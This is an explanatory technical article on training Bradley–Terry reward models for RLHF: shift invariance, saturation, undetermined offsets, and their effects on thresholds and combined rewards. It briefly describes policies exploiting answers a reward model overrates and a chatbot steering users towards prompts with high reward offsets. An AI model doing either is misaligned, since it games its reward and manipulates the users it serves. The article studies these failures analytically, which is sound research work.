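# Shift invariance and sigmoid saturation in Bradley–Terry reward models

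## How does a reward model learn from pairs of answers?

Shift invariance and sigmoid saturation are two properties of the loss function that most developers use to train reward models. A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for answers that people like better. Developers of language models use this number in place of a human judge because training needs far more judgements than people could supply. The usual loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers, so it does not fix a reward at which an answer becomes unacceptable (shift invariance). The loss also hardly changes once a bad answer scores well below a good one, however bad the answer is (saturation).

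Reward models come from a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly. Preferences matter most for qualities that a program can't check, such as tone, helpfulness and much of what people mean by safety.

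### Choosing between two answers

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to bring down a toddler's fever, and the chatbot drafts four answers. The good one gives the right dose of paracetamol for the child's weight and lists the signs that call for a doctor. The mediocre one recommends only rest and water. The mildly harmful one recommends a cold bath, which will make the child shiver and cry. The catastrophic one recommends an adult dose of paracetamol every hour, which could destroy the child's liver. An annotator sees two of these answers and picks the better one. The training data contain the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not the annotator's reasons.

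*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, screened partly for their skill at spotting potentially harmful text. To save time, each contractor ranked four to nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so many of the comparisons were close calls or matters of taste.

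The contractors on that project also rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as violent content or harmful advice. The reward model's loss used only which answer the contractors preferred, not these ratings or checkboxes. The team also asked for a while whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text.

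Comparisons discard a lot of information, but they are used mostly because they are easier to get right. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recommends them for experiments where "no natural measuring scale is available", such as judgements of taste or smell. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people in some domains could compare two clips of behaviour more easily than they could score one, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same reason, that comparisons are often easier and more reliable than numerical scores. For example, two annotators may disagree over whether an answer deserves a 4 or a 6 but agree that it is better than the other one.

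The drawback is that every judgement is relative. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need not be correct; it only has to be preferred to the alternative shown. If an annotator sees only the two worst fever answers, they choose the cold bath, and the data labels it "preferred", just as it would label the good answer in another pair. The annotator doesn't have to be a person. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes current practice as using human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

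### A language model with a single output

Most reward models start life as language models. A language model ends in a layer that converts its internal state into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To build a reward model, developers remove this layer and attach a much smaller one, the reward head, which returns a single number. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, writes the result as

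r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. The hidden state h is the vector of numbers the network computes at the last token of the answer. The head multiplies each entry of h by a learned weight from w, adds up the products, and adds a learned constant b. It uses the last token because the network has not processed the whole text before then. Developers discard any outputs from the head at earlier tokens.

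Reward models vary widely in size. Roitman gives a range from about 350 million parameters to models built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable. At the small end, the experiments in *OR Else* (2026) use a frozen Llama model of about 1 billion parameters and train only a head of about 1 million, with one hidden layer in place of the plain weighted sum. Although this model has the standard form, after three passes over 8,000 pairs it put only 60–61% of its own training pairs in the right order, where guessing would get 50%.

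According to Lambert, developers most often make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. The InstructGPT team found that even a single pass caused overfitting when they shuffled all the pairs together, since each answer then appeared in several separate updates. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update.

### From two scores to a probability

The network produces one reward per answer, but the data contain only choices. Something has to connect the two, and in most reward models this is the Bradley–Terry model. In its original form the model gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the combined strength:

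P(A preferred to B) = strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B))

A reward is the logarithm of such a strength, so it can take any value, positive or negative. Substituting e^r for each strength, and dividing top and bottom by the strength of A, gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. If two answers have equal rewards, each therefore has a 0.5 probability of being preferred.

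The reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the rejected one is the reward gap, Δ. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(Δ)

with the natural logarithm. In words, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator in fact made. Training adjusts the weights of the network to make the average loss over all pairs as small as possible, which is the same as making the recorded choices as probable as possible.

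Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the good fever answer 1.0 and the mediocre one −0.5. The annotator prefers the good answer.

- The gap is Δ = 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5.
- The predicted probability is σ(1.5) = 1 / (1 + 0.223) ≈ 0.82.
- The loss is −log 0.82 ≈ 0.20.

If the two rewards had been equal, the loss would have been log 2, or about 0.69. If the annotator had picked the mediocre answer instead, the gap would have been −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. A training step on the original pair raises the reward of the good answer relative to the mediocre one, and this effect gets smaller as the gap widens.

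The gap also determines the odds that an annotator will prefer the good answer. A gap of 1.5 corresponds to odds of e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward-model training as logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences in reward.

Because each answer has a single reward, reward gaps add and odds multiply. If the mediocre answer also beats the cold-bath answer at 4.5 to 1, the gap between the good answer and the cold-bath answer must be 3.0, and the odds about 20 to 1, even if no annotator compared those two. This property, the transitivity of odds, lets a reward model combine thousands of scattered comparisons into one scale. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this property to a 1955 derivation by the statistician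 I. J. Good, who showed that the whole model follows from it.

The assumption is also strong, and real judges can violate it. Bradley reported that the model usually fitted data from food and consumer tests well. When it failed, one or more of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and judges may have reacted to that characteristic whenever it appeared. A dangerous answer among dull ones could plausibly cause the same failure, though Bradley's evidence concerns products, not text.

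Zermelo used the formula to rate chess players in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 in work on taste tests, including one in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on different diets. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used it to train neural networks on people's choices between one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Others then tried the approach on tasks such as summarisation, and in 2022 InstructGPT extended it to the kinds of requests people typically send to a chatbot.

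*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the Bradley–Terry objective the default for reward modelling from pairwise preferences. The main alternative is the generative reward model, a language model that judges answers by writing out a verdict. In *RRC* (2026), a study of how to turn such verdicts into rewards, researchers trained both kinds of model on the same 40,500 preference examples. Lambert reports that generative models still tend to score lower on tests of reward-model quality.

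### What developers do with the scores

The best-known use is reinforcement learning. The language model in training, the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The policy then maximises the average of

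r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model. If the policy has made an answer ten times as likely as it used to be, the penalty for that answer is β log 10, or about 2.3β. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the penalty its name. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, and a small one lets it chase reward.

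Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and use best-of-N sampling. The model writes, say, sixteen answers to a prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. Rejection sampling filters training data in a similar way. Developers generate many answers, score them, and fine-tune the language model on those that score well.

Picking the best of sixteen samples requires only that the reward model rank them in the right order. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, because an answer that scores far above the rest changes the policy more than one that scores slightly above them.

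### Two questions about four answers

Suppose annotators compare all six pairs of fever answers and never disagree, and the reward model learns to order every pair as they do. It ranks the good answer first, then the mediocre one, then the cold bath, then the hourly adult dose. It scores 100% on the usual measure, the share of pairs in the right order. A developer who wants a safe chatbot still needs to know two things that this score doesn't show.

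The border between what the chatbot may tell a parent and what it should not lies somewhere between the mediocre answer and the cold-bath answer. The annotators know roughly where it is, but nobody asked them. The developer can't work it out from the rewards either. If the mediocre answer scores −0.5, the negative score doesn't mean the answer is unacceptable, because adding 10 to all four rewards would leave every gap, and therefore every loss, unchanged.

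A doctor would see a much larger gap between advice to take a cold bath and advice that could cause liver failure than between a good answer and a thin one, but the annotator's click is the same in both cases. For the rewards to reflect the difference, the information has to come from how often annotators disagree, from comparisons with other answers, or from something beyond the choice, such as a rating of how much better the preferred answer is.

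## What does training on comparisons leave undetermined?

What holds for adding 10 to the four fever rewards holds for any number and any prompt. To prove it, let c(x) be any function of the prompt and replace the reward r(x, y) with

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For a pair in which the annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the new reward gap is

Δ′ = [r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = Δ

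Since the gap is unchanged, so is the loss for every pair. This is shift invariance.

Statisticians usually describe the freedom as a single constant c that can be added to every score. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) derives it for items in a single pool, such as tennis players. In a reward model's training data, both answers in a pair normally respond to the same prompt, so c can take a different value for each prompt. A dataset with 100,000 prompts therefore leaves 100,000 constants undetermined.

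### The same rewards for harmless and harmful answers

The cancellation is easy to see in the network's last layer, where the reward is w · h + b. The gap between two answers is w · (h⁺ − h⁻), without the bias b. The gradient of the loss with respect to b is

−(1 − σ(Δ)) × (1 − 1) = 0

Training on comparisons therefore never changes b, which keeps its starting value unless the developer adds something else, such as a penalty that shrinks all weights towards zero. Anything else the two hidden states share also cancels. For example, if one entry of h encodes "this question is about a sick child" and has the same value for both answers, the pair has no effect on the weight for that entry.

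Suppose the data contain two prompts. One asks how to boil an egg, and both answers are harmless, but the second leaves out the cooking time. The other is the fever question, and the only answers are the cold bath and the hourly adult dose. For each prompt, nine out of ten annotators prefer the first answer, so the best-fitting reward gap is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The two reward models below fit these labels equally well, with an average loss of about 0.33.

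| Answer | Rewards centred on zero | Rewards after a shift of +5 (egg) and −5 (fever) |
|---|---|---|
| Egg, full instructions | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| Egg, no cooking time | −1.1 | 3.9 |
| Fever, cold bath | 1.1 | −3.9 |
| Fever, hourly adult dose | −1.1 | −6.1 |

In the first model, the cold bath scores as well as a good egg recipe, and the potentially fatal dose scores the same as a recipe that omits the time. Most people would prefer the second model, but the labels don't distinguish it from the first. The choice affects the policy only in some settings. For example, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in tasks of variable length, rewards that differ by a constant can favour different behaviour.

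A real network scores every answer with the same weights rather than storing a separate constant for each prompt, so an update on one prompt shifts the rewards on others. If annotators rejected dangerous doses in favour of safe ones on other prompts, the network may learn to mark down dangerous doses in general, and both fever answers may end up below the egg answers. That would be sensible, but the offset also depends on the starting weights and on whatever style or length happened to win in other comparisons, and no label shows whether it is right. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code. Labels from such a dataset provide no basis for comparing a poem's reward with a program's.

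### Chains of comparisons

The number of free constants depends on which answers annotators compared. If each answer is a dot and a line joins every two answers that someone compared, each connected group of dots has its own free constant. With n answers in k groups, k constants are free and the labels can fix at most n − k independent reward differences.

This can cause problems within a single prompt. If annotators compare the good fever answer with the mediocre one, and the cold bath with the hourly dose, but never compare answers across the two pairs, the labels don't determine whether the cold bath is worse than the mediocre answer. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, call the fitted probability for such a pair "arbitrary", because every value from 0 to 1 is consistent with some best-fitting solution. InstructGPT's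 rankings avoided the problem within each prompt, since a ranking compares every answer with every other.

Many datasets are much sparser. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes the typical case as N answers with N/2 comparisons, so that each answer appears only once. By contrast, it cites a public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models using 1.7 million comparisons. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons. A reward model can be trained on fewer only because it generalises from one answer to similar ones.

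Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend the idea of connectivity to models that generalise. For any two reward functions that the network could represent, they divide how much the functions' reward gaps differ on the training pairs by how much the functions differ over the test answers to each prompt. The connectivity degree is the lowest such ratio. When it is low, two functions can nearly agree on all the training pairs and still disagree about the test answers. The paper's upper bound on the error in the learned gaps is inversely proportional to the connectivity degree.

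They then trained four linear reward heads, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, and tested all four on general requests from UltraFeedback, one of those datasets. The test labels came from another reward model.

| Training data | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Test pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 82.2% |
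| SHP | 15.14 | 78.4% |

The two datasets that emphasise safety, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, had the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy. The relationship is loose, since accuracy was higher on UltraFeedback than on SHP despite a lower connectivity degree, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to UltraFeedback's larger reward gaps. Their accuracy measure also compares answers only within a prompt, so a reward model with badly wrong offsets between prompts could get a perfect score.

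One way to join the groups is to ask annotators to compare answers to different prompts. If such comparisons link every prompt, only one constant remains undetermined for the whole dataset. Sun and colleagues found, using simulated annotators on two datasets, that this produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons, especially when the two answers to a prompt were of similar quality. But they measured the improvement by best-of-N sampling, which depends only on the order of answers within each prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether the offsets improved. The simulated annotators were also noisy copies of another reward model, and people may find it much harder to judge whether an answer about a fever is better than an egg recipe.

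### The unit of reward

Doubling the rewards does change the loss. In the egg example, it would raise the gap from 2.2 to 4.4, the predicted probability from 0.90 to 0.99 and the average loss from 0.33 to 0.45. The labels therefore favour one scale, but that scale measures reward gaps relative to the noise in the annotators' choices.

Sun and colleagues trace this unit to the size of annotators' errors. Suppose each annotator perceives an answer's true reward plus a personal error, and picks whichever answer seems better. If the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal), the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model. If the errors are s times as large, the probability becomes σ(true gap / s), and the labels determine only the ratio of the true gap to s.

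Careful annotators might prefer the full egg recipe nine times out of ten, which gives a fitted gap of 2.2. Hurried annotators might prefer it seven times out of ten, which gives a gap of about 0.85 for the same recipes. If careful annotators label the medical questions and hurried ones label the cooking questions, a gap of 1 does not represent the same difference in quality in both sets.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) generalizes the problem. In its model, the log odds of a choice equal the reward gap multiplied by the annotator's attention, plus a default lean towards one answer. Any rewards can reproduce the observed probabilities exactly, given the right defaults. Even with no defaults, any rewards that put the answers in the right order can fit if attention varies suitably from pair to pair. More labels of the same kind, or a larger network, can't resolve this. This is a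 worst case, because attention can differ freely between pairs. If attention is the same for every pair, the probabilities again determine the rewards up to a common scale and the usual shifts.

### Labels that never conflict

Sometimes no set of finite rewards minimizes the loss. If every annotator prefers the good fever answer to the hourly adult dose, the loss for that pair is 0.13 at a gap of 2, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling as the gap widens. Disagreement stops the gap from growing. With nine annotators against one, widening the gap beyond 2.2 raises the loss on the one dissenting label by more than it lowers the loss on the other nine.

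A finite best fit exists if and only if the items cannot be split into two groups where one group won every comparison between them. The mathematician Lester Ford gave this condition in 1957, and Butler and Whelan restate it in this form. Suppose annotators sometimes disagree about the order of the good answer, the mediocre answer and the cold bath, but always reject the hourly dose. The gaps among the first three are then finite, and the best-fit reward for the hourly dose is minus infinity. The labels determine that it ranks last, but not by how much. Catastrophic answers are especially likely to have this problem, because annotators rarely disagree about them.

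A prompt with only two answers and one label always fails Ford's condition. Trained reward models still produce finite rewards, for reasons that have little to do with that label. *ResponseRank* credits the smoothness of neural networks, which gives similar answers similar rewards, so conflicting labels on one pair limit the reward gap on another. Stopping after one pass through the data also helps. Fang and colleagues describe a more deliberate fix, a ridge penalty, which adds the squared rewards, scaled by a constant, to the training loss. This guarantees a unique solution even when comparisons are missing. If each answer had its own freely adjustable reward, the penalty would also centre every connected group on zero, since that makes the squares smallest. The egg and fever answers would again get identical rewards. The penalty makes the solution unique by adding a convention that contains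 no information about harm.

### What more data can recover

Given these gaps, it may seem surprising that reward models work at all. The main positive result comes from Sun and colleagues, who proved that with enough comparisons the learned reward converges to the true one "up to an additive constant". They assume the following:

- A fixed, known embedding turns each prompt and answer into a list of d numbers, and the true reward is a smooth function of that list.
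- The reward model is a large enough network on top of this embedding, with bounded weights, most of them zero.
- Training comes close to the lowest loss that the network can reach.
- Annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, and few pairs have preference probabilities near 0 or 1.

The last assumption is the most problematic for harmful answers. Sun and colleagues' bound on the error in a reward gap contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p lies between the true and the predicted probability. This factor is 4 when p is 0.5, about 100 when p is 0.99, and about 1,000 when p is 0.999. A small error in a probability near 1 can therefore produce a large error in the gap, and they recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward.

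The guaranteed rate can also be very slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the main term in the bound shrinks as n^(−k/(k + d)), where n is the number of pairs, k grows with the smoothness of the reward, and d is the dimension of the embedding. With k = 4 and d = 2,048, a million times as much data reduces this term by less than 3%. Real networks probably do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

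Whether the reward is determined up to a single constant, as in the theorem, also depends on which responses are compared. The proof allows pairs from different prompts, and a single constant is correct if the data contain enough of them. If every pair shares a prompt, the theorem covers only reward differences within each prompt. Adding any smooth function c(x) of the prompt to the reward would then fit the data equally well, so assuming smoothness isn't enough to determine c(x).

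Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy itself and uses β log(π/π_ref) as the reward. DPO finds the same policy as reinforcement learning if, for every possible answer, this reward equals the true reward plus some function of the prompt. But a prompt has infinitely many possible answers. If even one of them never appears in a comparison, its reward can change without affecting the loss, so the loss has many minimisers and only one gives the intended policy.

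Hong and colleagues also looked for the problem in practice. They took answers written for other prompts, which should score far below ordinary rejected answers because they don't address the question. After DPO training, these mismatched answers did not score substantially lower. Adding them to the loss as extra bad examples gave better results than DPO on open benchmarks. Hong and colleagues mainly criticize DPO, and they grant that the Bradley–Terry model performs adequately for training separate reward models.

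The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about unseen answers. Sun and colleagues assume that an unseen answer resembles answers that annotators have compared, and that similar answers have similar true rewards. Hong and colleagues let the unseen answer's reward vary freely. Sun and colleagues' assumption is reasonable for another polite version of "rest and drink water". It is riskier for the hourly adult dose, which differs from a safe answer by only a few words. Annotators also get few chances to reject such an answer if the chatbot rarely drafts it.

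## When does the missing zero point change what the trained model does?

In the standard form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the missing zero point makes no difference to which policy is best. For one prompt, the policy maximises

J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

If a developer adds c(x) to the reward of every answer, J rises by exactly c(x) for every policy, because the probabilities π(y | x) sum to 1. The ranking of policies by J therefore stays the same.

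The same result follows from the formula for the best policy. Define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. Adding c(x) to the rewards multiplies both the numerator of π* and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β). The two factors cancel, so π* stays the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this as a lemma: reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy. The paper's method, DPO, relies on a similar cancellation. Its implicit reward includes β log Z(x), which is impractical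 to compute but depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry loss.

What remains is the reward gap. For two answers A and B,

π*(A | x) / π*(B | x) = [ π_ref(A | x) / π_ref(B | x) ] × exp( (r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / β )

With β = 1, a gap of 4 divides the relative odds of the worse answer by 55, and a gap of 6 divides them by 403. If the reference model writes one hourly-dose answer for every 100 good fever answers, the best policy writes one for every 5,460 good answers at a gap of 4 and one for every 40,300 at a gap of 6. No finite gap reduces the rate to zero. A smaller β increases the effect of each gap. Meta used β = 0.01 for the smaller versions of Llama 2-Chat, its 2023 chatbot, where a gap of 0.04 has the same effect on the best policy as a gap of 4 at β = 1.

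The result also depends on the reference model's starting odds. If the reference model writes the worse answer 100 times as often as the better one, a reward gap of 4 at β = 1 still leaves the worse answer almost twice as likely. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning only if the optimal policy prefers the answers that people preferred, and reports that this condition often fails in practice.

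The cancellation also means a correct zero point would not help here. In the egg and fever example, one reward model scores the cold bath 1.1 and the hourly dose −1.1, while the other scores them −3.9 and −6.1. Both models produce the same policy, which mostly recommends the cold bath.

The missing zero point can change what the trained model does if the policy influences which prompts it receives. In a long conversation with a reward for each turn, the chatbot's answer affects the next prompt, so the chatbot can earn more reward by steering the user towards prompts with a high offset c(x).

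### Subtracting a baseline

The offset can still affect how training gets to the optimum. A policy-gradient algorithm samples answers and changes the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. Averaged over all answers, the offset contributes

c(x) · Σ_y π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = c(x) · ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = c(x) · ∇1 = 0

But a training step uses only a few samples, so the contributions don't cancel. The algorithm lowers the probability of whichever fever answer it draws if the rewards are −3.9 and −6.1, and raises it if they are 6.1 and 3.9.

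Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the average reward for the prompt. If the baseline for the fever prompt is −5, the two answers get 1.1 and −1.1, and the offset is gone. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. The mean contains any offset common to the group, so subtracting it removes that offset exactly (*Before the Rollout Ends*, 2026). *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the baseline is the policy's own average reward, the gradient becomes a sum over pairs of answers. Each pair is weighted by r(y₁) − r(y₂), the same kind of difference that the reward model learned from.

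Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, instead trains a second network to predict the reward, which has to learn each prompt's offset. Wu and colleagues argue that PPO can therefore produce different policies from two reward models with identical preference information. Rafailov and colleagues agree that the offset can make the gradient noisy and training unstable, although it leaves the optimum unchanged. Both claims can hold because a training run of limited length may stop before reaching the optimum. For a developer using PPO, an arbitrary offset is mostly a nuisance that better reward prediction reduces.

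### Cut-offs and selection across prompts

The offset matters when a developer compares a reward with a fixed number. Suppose a company blocks every answer that scores below 0. It would allow the cold-bath answer under one of the two reward models above, which scores it 1.1, and block it under the other, which scores it below 0. Roitman warns that a single Bradley–Terry score is not the probability that an answer is good, and says safety gating needs an extra calibration step.

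Cut-offs can work when the scorer learned from labels with a fixed meaning. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) describes a method that steers a model's reasoning until its safety score is at least 0. The score, which runs from −1 to 1, is rescaled from the output of Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged safe rose sharply as scores approached 0, then levelled off at about 90%, so the cut-off was meaningful even though some answers above it were still judged unsafe.

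Changing the scorer can also move the threshold. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) uses a safety judge's estimated probability as a reward. With a newer version of the judge, only one or two calibration examples would have moved the threshold to 0.86 under the paper's rule for setting it.

Developers also compare rewards across prompts when they filter training data and keep, say, the best 30% of all answers in a large pool. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this with six open reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on pairwise preferences and three on ratings. On HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, a cut-off set to keep 30% of answers on half of the prompts kept 26–35% on the other half. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the same cut-off kept 46–60% for five of the six models. Some of that increase may reflect better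 answers, because the datasets differ in where the answers came from and how people rated them.

Offsets between prompts account for much of the variation in scores. On HelpSteer2, average human ratings hardly differed from one prompt to another, but 34–64% of the variance in the models' scores was between prompts. Most reward models also gave lower scores to answers to longer prompts, while human ratings did not clearly differ with prompt length.

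These offsets contain some useful information. On HelpSteer, the answers that the six models selected had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the offsets by subtracting each prompt's average reward on a separate set of answers, the ratings of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest fall was for a model trained on pairwise preferences. Its training loss didn't depend on the offsets, so the useful information probably came from the weights that all prompts share.

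Training on the right offsets works better for selecting answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings with two losses. One penalised errors in both each prompt's average rating and the differences between answers, and the other penalised only errors in the differences. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained only on differences ordered slightly more pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%) but selected answers rated 0.12 points lower. Choosing between the two models by pair-ordering accuracy would therefore have meant using the one that was worse at selecting answers.

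It is less clear whether such selection errors affect the final chatbot. In a preliminary experiment, the same researchers trained one policy on data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered after removing the offsets. The two training sets differed substantially, but each policy won only 50–51% of comparisons with the model it started from. Since neither kind of filtering produced a detectable improvement, the experiment provides little evidence about which is better.

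### Switching between two reward models

Llama 2-Chat is a well-documented case in which the offset could affect reinforcement learning directly, despite the KL penalty. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and combined them as follows:

- If Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe answers, the policy received the safety score.
- If the safety score was below 0.15, the policy also received the safety score, whatever the prompt.
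- Otherwise the policy received the helpfulness score.

The 0.15 cut-off applies after a sigmoid maps the score to between 0 and 1, and corresponds to a raw score of about −1.7. On Meta's safety test set, the cut-off had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. Out of 100 unsafe answers, it would catch 55 and miss 45, and it would also flag about 7 safe ones. The misses matter little on tagged prompts, where the safety score is used anyway. On other prompts, an unsafe answer that scores above 0.15 gets the helpfulness model's score.

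On a tagged prompt, one model scores every answer, so its offset cancels as before. On an untagged prompt, two answers can get their rewards from different models. Suppose the fever question is untagged, the good answer gets a raw helpfulness score of 1.0, and the hourly dose gets a raw safety score of −3.0, which is below the cut-off. The gap is 4. Subtracting 5 from all the helpfulness scores for this prompt leaves the helpfulness model's training loss unchanged, but the good answer now gets −4.0, the gap becomes −1.0, and the policy learns to prefer the overdose. Adding 2 to all the safety scores instead raises the hourly dose to −1.0, or 0.27 after the sigmoid, which is above the cut-off, so its reward comes from the helpfulness model.

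These numbers are invented, and Meta had some protection against such failures. It added an auxiliary loss that trained the safety model on labels of safe and unsafe answers, and evaluated the cut-off against such labels. Nothing comparable fixed the zero point of the helpfulness scores. Meta also whitened the combined scores, rescaling them to a common mean and spread, which changed the size of every gap again.

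Newer research systems still combine rewards piecewise. *RUBAS* (2026) trains AI agents with a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. A completed run earns its rubric score, minus 0.6 if the agent left out its reasoning, and a run that hits the token limit gets a flat −0.5. This works because the rubric's points have a fixed meaning. If a Bradley–Terry model supplied the score instead, a low offset on one prompt could give running out of tokens a higher reward than finishing the task. *Jev-as-a-Reward* avoids this problem because it chooses the reward rule based on whether the prompt is harmful. All the answers in a GRPO group then follow the same rule, so the group mean removes any offset between the rules.

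### Adding rewards after a non-linear transformation

The missing zero point does no harm when two raw rewards are added. If one model's offset is c₁(x) and the other's is c₂(x), the total shifts by c₁(x) + c₂(x), which still depends only on the prompt. The same holds for any fixed weighted sum. The offset does matter if the rewards first pass through a nonlinear function such as log σ. For two answers with rewards of 1 and 3, the gap after this transformation is 0.26. If both rewards are 5 lower, the gap is 1.89, and the policy responds to it much more strongly.

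Developers may still want a curved function, because raw sums let a very good score on one quality make up for a poor score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, solve the offset problem by scoring each answer against a reference value for the same prompt:

u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) )

Any offset appears in both r and r_ref, so it cancels before the sigmoid is applied. If r_ref is the reward of a particular reference answer, u is the log-probability that an annotator would prefer y to that answer. For harmlessness, the reference answers were variations of "I can't answer that". A refusal would be too low a standard for helpfulness, so r_ref was instead an estimate of the 85th percentile of reward among the starting model's answers, based on 64 samples per prompt.

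They then add the transformed rewards. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given answer, the sum is the log-probability that the answer beats both references. Suppose one answer beats each reference with probability 0.9, and a second beats the helpfulness reference with probability 0.99 but the harmlessness reference with only 0.45. Their raw reward sums are equal, at about 4.4. Their transformed sums correspond to probabilities of 0.81 and 0.45, so the first answer gains on the second by a factor of 1.8 when β = 1.

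The transformation also limits the reward gained by improving an answer that is already good. Raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its relative odds by 10 under raw rewards, but by only 1.01 under transformed ones. Far below the reference, log σ is nearly a straight line, so the transformation nearly preserves the reward differences between bad answers.

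Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. The transformed rewards gave higher win rates than raw rewards at every distance from the starting model. Their ablation for helpfulness fits the theory. Subtracting the reference value without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as predicted, because the shift cancels under a KL penalty unless a non-linear transformation follows it. Applying the log-sigmoid without the reference value, which treats 0 as the border for every prompt, did worse than using raw rewards.

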